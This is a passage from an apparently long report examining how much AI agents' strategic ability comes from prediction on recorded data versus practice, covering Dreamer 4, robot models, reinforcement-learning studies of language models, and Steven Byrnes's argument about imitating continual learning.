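| Imitation from the world model | 97.3 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 obtained every item up to the stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and a diamond in 0.7%, or seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play. The difference between seven diamonds and none is unlikely to be luck, but an experienced human player would expect to get one within half an hour.

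The last two rows show the effect of imagined practice, since Dreamer 4 is the imitation agent with that practice added. The practice made almost no difference for the stone pickaxe, but for the iron pickaxe it raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time of successful attempts from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It therefore helped most on the long tasks, where small errors have the most time to compound.

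Learning to predict the game made an even larger difference. An imitator that started from the trained world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for one trained from scratch. The first imitator also beat one built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on far more data about the world in general. Part of the gain over the imitator trained from scratch may have come from extra data, since the world model learned from all the recordings and that imitator learned only from the relevant stretches. Still, this is good evidence that prediction can teach a network things useful for acting.

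OpenAI collected the recordings of contractors' play to build an earlier agent, VPT (video pretraining). It used them to train an inverse dynamics model, which then inferred the actions in 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. The version of VPT in the table learned by imitating those videos, with extra training on the early part of the game. It often made sticks but never a pickaxe. Dreamer 4 did far better with about a hundredth of the data, but the comparison favors Dreamer 4 because VPT was not told which item to get next.

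VPT then practised in the real game for 194,000 hours and learned to obtain diamonds and even diamond pickaxes. Dreamer 3 learned to get diamonds from 1,400 hours of its own play, without any human recordings, although its crafting was simplified. In a game, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences, practice with true feedback is still a very effective way to learn. Dreamer 4 matters more where practice is slow or dangerous.

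### Video with few action labels

Most video comes without a record of actions, so a world model that needed only a few action labels would be useful. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of their model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of it. They compared the generated video with what had happened, on a scale where 0% is a model trained without action labels and 100% is one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of labels, the model scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

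In another test, the researchers withheld all the action labels from two of the game's three dimensions, the Nether and the End. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers, so neither looks much like the ordinary world of forests and oceans. The model scored 76% and 80% there, although it had learned what the controls do only in the ordinary world. Its training data still included unlabelled video of both places, and when the researchers removed the Nether videos too, the model generated the Nether poorly. So the model could apply what it had learned about actions to a place in its training videos, but this doesn't show that it could do the same for a place absent from them.

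For the shop, this would mean that years of camera footage could provide most of the training data if someone had logged the manager's actions for a few weeks. But actions in Minecraft are key presses and mouse movements, whose effects usually appear on the screen at once. A loyalty scheme takes months to have an effect, and most of that effect happens out of the camera's view.

### What people supplied

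Dreamer 4 learned from records well suited to learning. The contractors already knew how to play, so their recordings showed how to succeed. The training program could also use the event log to identify when each task had succeeded, whereas a shop's log rarely shows which of last year's decisions were good.

People also wrote the plan that Dreamer 4 followed during the test, a list of 25 subgoals. The list starts with mining ten logs, crafting twenty planks, making and placing a crafting table, and crafting four sticks, and it ends with mining diamonds. The agent had to find trees, stone and iron in a world it had never seen and do all the digging and crafting, but it didn't have to figure out that mining diamonds requires iron.

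The imitation agent built on the world model did far worse when trained and tested without the list of task instructions. It made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. This comparison did not include the full Dreamer 4 agent, which also practiced in imagination.

The training settings also suggest that most of the long-range planning came from the list. The world model could take in only 9.6 seconds of past play, and training multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.997 for every frame of delay. At 20 frames a second, a reward ten seconds away counted for 55% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for less than 3%. With these settings, a diamond twenty minutes away would give the agent little reason to chop wood now.

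Hafner and colleagues present the result as a demonstration of successful long-horizon strategies. The behaviour is certainly long-horizon, but it is weaker evidence of strategy in the wider sense, because the agent was told which goal to pursue at each stage. People in the recordings had also pursued all of these goals, and the opponents were monsters, which don't adapt to a player's habits.

Dreamer 4 counts against the sceptical argument's claim that a useful simulator would already need the missing ability. Training in its world model improved a policy beyond what imitation had achieved, without any practice in the real game, so it meets even the strict reading of "without interactive real-world experience". The simulator was far from perfect, since items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason, which would be a serious fault in a simulated stockroom. The researchers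 leave longer memory, training on general internet video and the automatic discovery of subgoals to future work.

### From the game to the physical world

Robots lack Minecraft's exact rules and abundant recordings. As a first step toward robotics, Hafner and colleagues trained their world model on 180 hours of robot video, including failures and successes. In a test of the world model rather than a policy, people could steer a simulated robot arm to pick up objects, move a towel or turn over a bowl.

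In June 2025, LeCun's group at Meta went further with V-JEPA 2, which applies his plan of watching first and acting later to real robot arms. The researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict compressed descriptions of missing parts of a scene. They then froze the part that produces these descriptions and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arms' movements. This taught the predictor how the description of a scene would change after a given movement.

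The system receives a picture of the desired result. It uses its learned model for model predictive control, choosing the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture and replanning after each one. This requires no reward and no training on the task. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in about 65% to 80% of attempts.

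About 62 hours of other people's robot recordings were enough for the system to handle objects in simple ways in a new room. This supports LeCun's expectation that a system that has watched enough needs little experience of acting. But people again divided the task into steps, by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages of picking up and placing an object. The system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and its performance depended on the camera's position, which the researchers chose after trying several.

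Most commercial robot developers instead use vision-language-action models, which typically start from a model trained on images and text and then learn to output a robot's movements. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. In a trial with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

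Whether this counts as an achievement of learning from records depends on how the model trained, which Google DeepMind's disclosures about the model family only partly explain. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that an earlier version learned from recordings of many kinds of robot, using a method that transfers skills from one robot body to another. Google DeepMind (2026) lists the training data for a smaller model in the family, Gemini Robotics On-Device, as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. Both descriptions are compatible with training by imitation alone.

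The production-line result followed a few weeks of post-training, which Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited with a marked improvement, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). Post-training can mean imitating more demonstrations of the task or practising it and learning from the results, and Cardenas's remark fits either. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 96% as achieved from fixed records alone. He also said that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, which suggests that what it learned beforehand carried over well.

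The 96% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of reliability. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept for which Google DeepMind hadn't disclosed the number or length of the attempts or the speed of the line. If 96% were the success rate for each bracket, fewer than half of all sets of twenty brackets would be free of mistakes.

The trial is still relevant to strategy because a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands. Dreamer 4 used a hand-written list to keep track of the job. A learned model can evidently replace that list when the job is to put brackets in a known order, although the factory had already decided that order.

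## How much of a language-model agent's strategy comes from prediction, and how much from practice?

It is unclear whether the bracket-packing robot's last weeks of training were imitation, practice or both. Developers of language-model agents openly use both, but it is hard to work out how much each contributed to an agent's strategy.

### How developers make an agent

In *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe describes the usual training stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which learns to predict a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, and picks up most of its knowledge of the world in the process. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on a much smaller set of examples, which experts select or a stronger model generates. This is imitation learning, and it gives the model a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

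In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets a score called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the others. Suppose the model tries eight times to repair the shop's stock-control program, and two of the repairs pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If a pointless step appears in all eight attempts, the two increases and six decreases in its probability cancel out.

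An agent's attempt can have many steps, in which it runs code or queries a database and reads the results, but it usually gets a single reward at the end. Wolfe notes that training normally adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own words, not those of the results. So this practice trains the policy directly but doesn't directly train the agent to predict consequences. Pre-training does, because it trains the model to predict records that include results as well as actions.

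Of the five sources of learning, pre-training on text uses records of others acting. Fine-tuning does too, but a stronger model may have written the examples. If that model had practised, the model trained on its examples gets some of the benefit without practising. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics is practice in software with true feedback. When another language model plays the customer, it is closer to practice in a learned simulator. Models learn little directly from the physical and social world, apart from people's ratings of answers and any data from customers' use that developers add to training.

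### What the agents can do now

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. That is more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier, though Fable 5.2 still failed on 59% of projects.

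The projects test long, unfamiliar work, but the client supplies the goal and nobody is trying to beat the agent. In the vending-machine test, every model earned less against rivals than alone.

Language models can also control bodies to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

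### Could the base model have done it already?

One way to measure what practice added is to compare a trained model with the base model it came from. With one attempt each, the trained model nearly always wins. But it may have learned something new, or it may just have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

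pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a pass@256 of about 92%.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten pricing problems in a single attempt. Practice raises this chance to 90% on six of them and reduces it to zero on the other four. The model becomes much more useful because its average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises from 5% to 54%. But it can now solve only six of the problems, so its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

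In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

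Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming because the code has to pass every test. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised its success rate no matter how many attempts it was given.

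Pass@256, though, overstates strategic ability, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. A shop owner can't repeat the same month 256 times and keep the best result. In mathematics, a checker can pick out the one correct answer, but a base model that produces one excellent business plan and 255 bad ones is useful only if somebody can tell which plan is good. Reliability is a large part of strategic ability, and everyone in this dispute agrees that practice improves it.

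### Getting more out of a base model

If practice only makes likely solutions likelier, a better way of choosing the base model's words might do the same without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with power sampling, which chooses whole answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the probability the base model gives the answer and α is above 1. They used α = 4, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

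This differs from running a model at a low temperature, which sharpens each choice of word separately. Suppose a shop plan can start with a sale or with a new display. The model gives the sale a probability of 0.4, and always continues it in the same way. It gives the display 0.6, split equally between three continuations. With α = 4, the comparison for whole plans is

sale : display = 0.4⁴ : 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0256 : 0.0048

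so the program chooses the sale 84% of the time. Sharpening only the first step compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses the sale 16% of the time. Power sampling thus takes some account of where a first step leads, although it looks for plans that are likely in the base model's eyes, which need not be good.

Calculating p^α for every possible answer is impossible, so the program works on one draft at a time. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing probabilities. Then it extends the draft and repeats. Karan and Du estimate that this takes nearly nine times as many words as answering normally. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

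Power sampling raised the accuracy of one mathematical base model with 7 billion weights from 49.6% to 74.8% on the MATH500 problem set, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-learning model scored 53.7%, though that model had practiced on mathematics. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 69.0%, so most of the gain there came from making the model's output less random.

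Power sampling does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a newer model with 4 billion weights on AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, the base model scored 10.0%, power sampling 9.6% and the trained model 23.1%. They limited the length of every response, and power sampling more often reached the limit without giving an answer. At least in this set-up, choosing likely answers did not produce the improvement that practice did.

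They also measured how much of the trained model's behaviour the base model had to borrow to perform nearly as well. Both models read the same unfinished answer. Where their preferred next tokens (words or parts of words) differed, the program used the trained model's choice; otherwise it sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%. The combination therefore recovered about 90% of the gain while taking only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

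One of those words was "Alright", which the trained model usually began with. Forcing the base model to start with it raised its score to 13.2%, more than a third of the total gain. Later word choices contributed more. When the program always used the base model's most probable word at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, so the benefit came mainly from the trained model's choice of words.

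The experiment shows that the base model could carry out a good solution once something had steered it there. It does not show that prediction accounts for 96% of the result. A shop manager's day might be 96% routine too, and the remaining decisions could still determine whether the shop survives. In the experiment, the borrowed words changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, and its answers became nearly twice as long.

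### Skills that practice can build

Other researchers have found that practice sometimes lets a model solve problems that seem out of the base model's reach. In the best-controlled studies, they train a network from scratch so that they know exactly what its pre-training contained.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial language in which certain strings of letters can turn into single letters, and vice versa. They pre-trained a small network on long chains of steps that each applied one rule. The network then practised reducing a long string to a target letter, and earned a reward only for a properly formatted answer with the correct final letter. Reducing the harder strings one rule at a time would take too many words, so they required shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae"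 can become "a" in a single step, a kind of step that pre-training had never included.

The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After practice, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. During practice, it first got better at single steps, then began to combine them, and eventually applied the shortcuts it had found to new problems.

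For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy to imitate its own successful attempts, much as Douglas and colleagues did with noughts and crosses. This copy improved faster at first, then stalled. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules but happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so a bad habit that appears in many failed attempts becomes less likely.

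They then varied the pre-training and kept the practice the same. Networks that had seen few runs of consecutive shortening steps never reliably found the shortcuts, even when the data contained as many shortening steps overall, but scattered. For the shop, this suggests that a log of managers carrying plans through to the end would prepare a model for practice better than the same decisions in isolation, although results from strings of letters may not apply to retail.

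The main result also held when a language model with 4 billion weights simplified logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved the harder circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After practice, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly applied one shortcut in seven of nine circuits, though it had never seen that shortcut demonstrated or needed it during practice.

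In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with functions that rearrange text. A model that already knew the individual functions learned through practice to work out new combinations, such as g(f(x)), including longer ones than it had practised. The ability carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Next-word training on the same data did not produce these results.

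The type of practice matters a lot. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had practised two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had their model practise combining skills. Someone who has practised pricing and ordering separately may also need to practise running a sale, where each depends on the other. Longer practice may help too. *ProRL* (2025), which Abdulsalam and colleagues cite, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model doesn't solve even when sampled extensively.

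### Practice needs something to work on

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail, which explains many of the disappointing results. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight more than 99% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a little imitation. They found problems at the edge of a model's ability, wrote example solutions to 20 of them with a teacher's help, and trained the model on those solutions before having it practise. Three rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a small number of good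 examples can make extensive practice worthwhile.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled both kinds of training. They pre-trained small networks on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then varied the difficulty of the practice. On problems as long as those in pre-training, practice raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Practice on much easier or much harder problems was less effective.

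They also put the same arithmetic in a new setting, for example teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, practice did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, practice transferred the skill even to problems with 20 operations. So practice could extend the skill to much harder problems, but only after the model had learned some of the new setting through prediction.

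In *Select and Improve* (2026), practice never produced a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught one version of a language model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, another by working backwards from the result, and a third by using either method at random. After practice on longer puzzles, the third version learned which method suited each puzzle and got at least 95% right. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Similarly, a manager who has only ever cut prices might get very good at price cuts without thinking of moving the product display.

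That seems to contradict the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues saw. The length of practice could explain some of the difference. Practice lasted 500 to 1,000 updates here, while those shortcuts only became common after about 5,000, although updates in such different set-ups aren't strictly comparable. The kind of novelty also differs. A shortcut joins steps the network already takes, but someone who works only forwards could practise for a long time without producing any part of a backward solution.

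### Copying and practising at the same tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the problem stays the same while the model works on it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares training methods on longer tasks in which each action changes the situation. The tasks are household chores in a text-only house and customer service, with a language model playing the customers. All the results in a column below start from the same model, which has 7 billion weights for the chores and 8 billion for customer service.

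| Further training | Household chores | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Imitating its own successes | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| Imitating an expert or stronger model | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Practice for reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Practice at predicting results, then for reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Imitating skilled agents worked about as well as practice on the chores, and better than practice in customer service. The best results on the chores came from two-part practice, in which the model first earned rewards for predicting the results of its own actions, with predictions judged by how close they were in meaning to what happened, and then practised completing the tasks. On chores unlike those in training, this method reached 90.1%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary practice and 77.6% for imitation. Learning the effects of actions apparently helped most in unfamiliar situations,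 as we would expect from the sceptical argument's first premise.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied pass@k to an agent that searches for information. Some questions needed two searches, and the second depended on what the first had found. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77, a copy trained to imitate expert searches solved 73, and a copy that had practised solved 81.

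Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that practice gives agents new abilities, but the evidence is thin. Of the six questions that only one of the two models solved, the practised copy solved five and the starting model solved one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The practised copy's advantage over the imitator is more convincing, with a split of nine to one. The practised copy had mainly become better at using what it found, and its searches had improved less.

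### Bringing out or building up

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "already in the base model". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a trivial sense it already contains every plan anyone could write. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need.

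If a base model has an independent 30% chance of getting each of ten decisions in a shop plan right, it will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice raises each chance to 90%, the whole plan succeeds 35% of the time. Because the base model already made each decision correctly some of the time, an evaluator who examined the decisions separately would say that practice had only brought out existing abilities. But testing the base model on the full plan, even 1,024 times, would almost certainly lead the same evaluator to conclude that it couldn't do it.

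This is probably why both sides have good evidence. On short problems that the base model knows well, practice mostly selects among abilities the model already has. On longer problems, it can assemble abilities that were practically out of reach, provided the base model sometimes gets the parts right and the practice includes tasks of intermediate difficulty. Strategy involves long sequences of decisions, so practice should contribute more to it than to school mathematics. AlphaStar's rise from middling imitator to grandmaster fits this, as does the fact that Dreamer 4's imagined practice helped most with its longest tasks.

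However, an agent can gain skill from another agent's practice. Yue and colleagues found that a weaker model could solve more problems after imitating a stronger one, and in the household chores, expert records helped as much as practice did. The case for practice is strongest when there is no stronger model or expert to imitate.

### What the strongest agents can settle

We can't tell from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra whether prediction alone could produce a comparable strategist, because developers don't publish comparisons between the base models of their best systems and copies with different further training. TasteVal couldn't show where its models had learned to experiment for the same reason. The controlled studies only partly make up for the missing comparisons, because their models are far smaller and their tasks mostly have one right answer and no opponents.

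Even a base model may no longer be trained only on human records. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which developers keep the prediction loss but narrow the data towards the tasks the model will face later. The web also now contains a lot of text written by models that had practised. A base model trained on that text is still learning from records, but they include records of practice, so its ability is weaker evidence about what human writing alone can teach.

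The strongest agents provide better evidence about the role of physical experience. In February, Yang (2026) argued in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that language-model agents had become superhuman in games, mathematics and programming, where practice was fast and inexpensive, but not in robotics, scientific experiments or machine-learning engineering, where each action was slow or expensive. By October, Opus 5.5 was choosing machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the best human experts in TasteVal. These experiments are still done in software, but a single one can take hours.

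An agent that can do two fifths of a sample of freelance projects to a professional standard must have learned most of what it needed from text and software, because it has no body and has never met a client. On the lenient reading of the question, which allows practice in software, this is evidence against the sceptical argument's conclusion. On the strict reading, which doesn't allow it, these agents are not a counterexample, because they have all had a great deal of such practice.

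The humanoid result supports the same conclusion, but with more reservations. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated body in more than half of its episodes, but developers don't publish every environment their models train in, so it may have practised on simulated robots before. Falls in simulation also do no damage. The freelance projects end when the agent hands over its work, so they don't test whether it can handle the later consequences of its decisions. A shopkeeper has to do this every month, while dealing with suppliers and rivals who remember those decisions.

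## Can learning from new experience itself be learned by imitation?

Suppose the shop model detects in its second month that some customers are borrowing umbrellas for free, by buying one on a wet morning and returning it for a refund the same evening. Nothing in the shop's records describes a borrower, but the idea leads to others, such as a deposit, a rental fee and a rack of used umbrellas. A good manager would use and refine these ideas for years.

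A model with fixed weights can record facts in notes, but it is much less clear whether it can acquire concepts missing from its training and build further concepts on them. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that it mostly can't, and that training it to imitate people who learn won't help.

Byrnes's complaint is narrower than Sutton's. He thinks language models have a decent understanding of everything people have written down, and he warns readers not to conclude that the models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence. His concern is whether they can go beyond that knowledge. A group of brilliant people sealed in a building for 100 years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights would do the same, however much text they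 could process at once.

### One learner watching another

Byrnes's main example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random weights, and as it plays, its code keeps adjusting them to predict future scores better. After a million steps it plays well. Now suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, watches all of this and trains to predict the program's next move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

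The algorithm that trained the transformer to predict moves has stopped, and the transformer is now supposed to continue a different one, the algorithm by which the Breakout program learned. That program learned by changing its weights, but the transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its input. It would have to use these to reproduce the results of millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving until it plays far better than any play it was shown. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not the process by which that person learned it, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

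He agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, because it could search all possible programs for the right learning algorithm. But training a transformer searches only the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. So he concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to run them, using code that changes the weights. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself rather than just imitating a learner.

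One critic objected that a system could learn by imitation which learning algorithm to run. If engineers wrote a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, and the way people learn were in that family, training on human behaviour could find the right settings. Byrnes accepted this in principle. Imitation could then tune a learning algorithm, but engineers would still have to supply the code that changes the weights.

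The argument doesn't show that a system needs real-world experience before deployment. Byrnes applies it to reinforcement learning too, and an agent that had spent ten years running real shops would have the same problem if its developers then froze its weights. A model trained only on records could keep learning if its developers added a good way to update its weights during use.

### Why the number of layers matters

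A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves up the stack. When layer 5 processes a word, it can use what layer 4 computed for any earlier word, but not what layer 40 computed. A network with L layers can therefore carry out at most about L successive dependent steps before it produces its next token, however long the text in its context is. If every update in a learning process takes at least one layer, a network with 100 layers can fit at most 100 successive updates into one pass, whereas the Breakout program made a million.

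Researchers have shown that a transformer's layers can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. Byrnes thinks future models might use this to match what people can learn in a minute, because people can't form many new concepts in that time either.

To show why this matters for concepts, he proposes a thought experiment. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data. Then they put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another. For instance, an eigenvector is a nonzero vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without moving it off its original line. A reader can't understand that definition without knowing what a matrix is and how it acts on a vector.

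A student would spend weeks on the early chapters, and learning about matrices would have changed her brain by the time she reached eigenvectors. The model's weights would be unchanged when it reached the same chapter, so it would have to work out matrices, then multiplication, then eigenvectors within one pass, and start again for the next token. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

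The umbrella borrowers are a much easier case, because the training data already covers refunds and rentals, and the new idea differs only slightly from them. The argument is strongest where new concepts depend on other new concepts.

### Notes and stored context

Language models can also partly get around the limit on layers by writing. When a model writes a token, a result from its last layer becomes an input to its first. After T tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps in a model with L layers can be about T × L, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could carry out about a million steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation, which its early layers could then use.

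Byrnes answers that the notes are equivalent to more textbook pages. The books probably contain a similar explanation already, and the model processes both with the same weights and the same number of layers. If a student could send her notebook back to herself at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to understand it. He doubts that a network never trained on linear algebra could understand eigenvectors from any text in a single pass.

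One of his critics thought such a text might exist for a slightly better model. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, notice when an explanation isn't working, and try another. The critic agreed that models of the time were bad at this and that such training might be very inefficient.

Writing is also more limited than the figure of a million steps suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits from the network's last layer back to its first, while a single update can change billions of weights. A long explanation carries much more information than one token, but the model still has to interpret it in later passes.

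The same critic argued that a model's stored context can substitute for updated weights. A transformer keeps the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens and uses them in every later pass. It may make little difference to the next pass's computation whether a useful number is in this store or in the weights. Byrnes replied that early layers can use only what early layers produced, so the deepest layers' results are unavailable in the early layers, where a new line of thought begins. The critic accepted this description of the architecture, but the two still disagreed about whether written tokens could make up for the limitation.

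A recurrent network might relax the limit, because it carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. Byrnes allows that a network with a billion such numbers could in principle reproduce a billion changing weights, but he doesn't believe that training would ever find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

### A model from 1930

The experiment most similar to the linear algebra one is in *Introducing talkie* by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026). They trained a language model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers and their programs. To test whether such models could learn to program from examples, they showed the models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

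The models did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on the modern web, though their performance improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, an example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions.

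This is what Byrnes would predict, but it only weakly supports his view. The model saw a handful of examples instead of a textbook, and it is much less capable than the leading models of 2026. Its training text was also poor. In a separate test, models trained on computer transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The filtering was also imperfect, since the model knew a few facts about the Second World War. A larger model of the same kind, with a full programming textbook and plenty of room to write notes, would be a much better test.

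### Copying a learner's progress

The most direct attempt to teach learning by imitation is algorithm distillation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved everything each learner did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action a from the history h before it and the current observation o, using the loss

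L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

Because the learner keeps improving, the transformer can predict the learner's next action well only if it also predicts the improvement. That improvement is visible only if the history spans several attempts.

In one task, an agent starts in the middle of a dark room, a 9-by-9 grid, and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It knows its own position and gets a reward whenever it is on the goal. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better from one attempt to the next at finding goals in new positions. To do this nearly perfectly, it needed about two to four attempts in its input at once. A transformer trained only on expert runs failed to learn in most of the tasks, presumably because experts who already know where the goal is never have to look for it.

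The transformer also needed fewer attempts to learn than the algorithm it had copied. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from the original histories, so the transformer learned to improve in larger steps. The original algorithm still ended up slightly better.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out that a much simpler rule could produce these results in the dark room. The agent would return to the spot where an earlier attempt found a reward, and otherwise wander. There are only 81 possible goals, and they all call for the same behaviour, so the transformer may have learned how to search a room and remember a location without learning a reinforcement learning algorithm.

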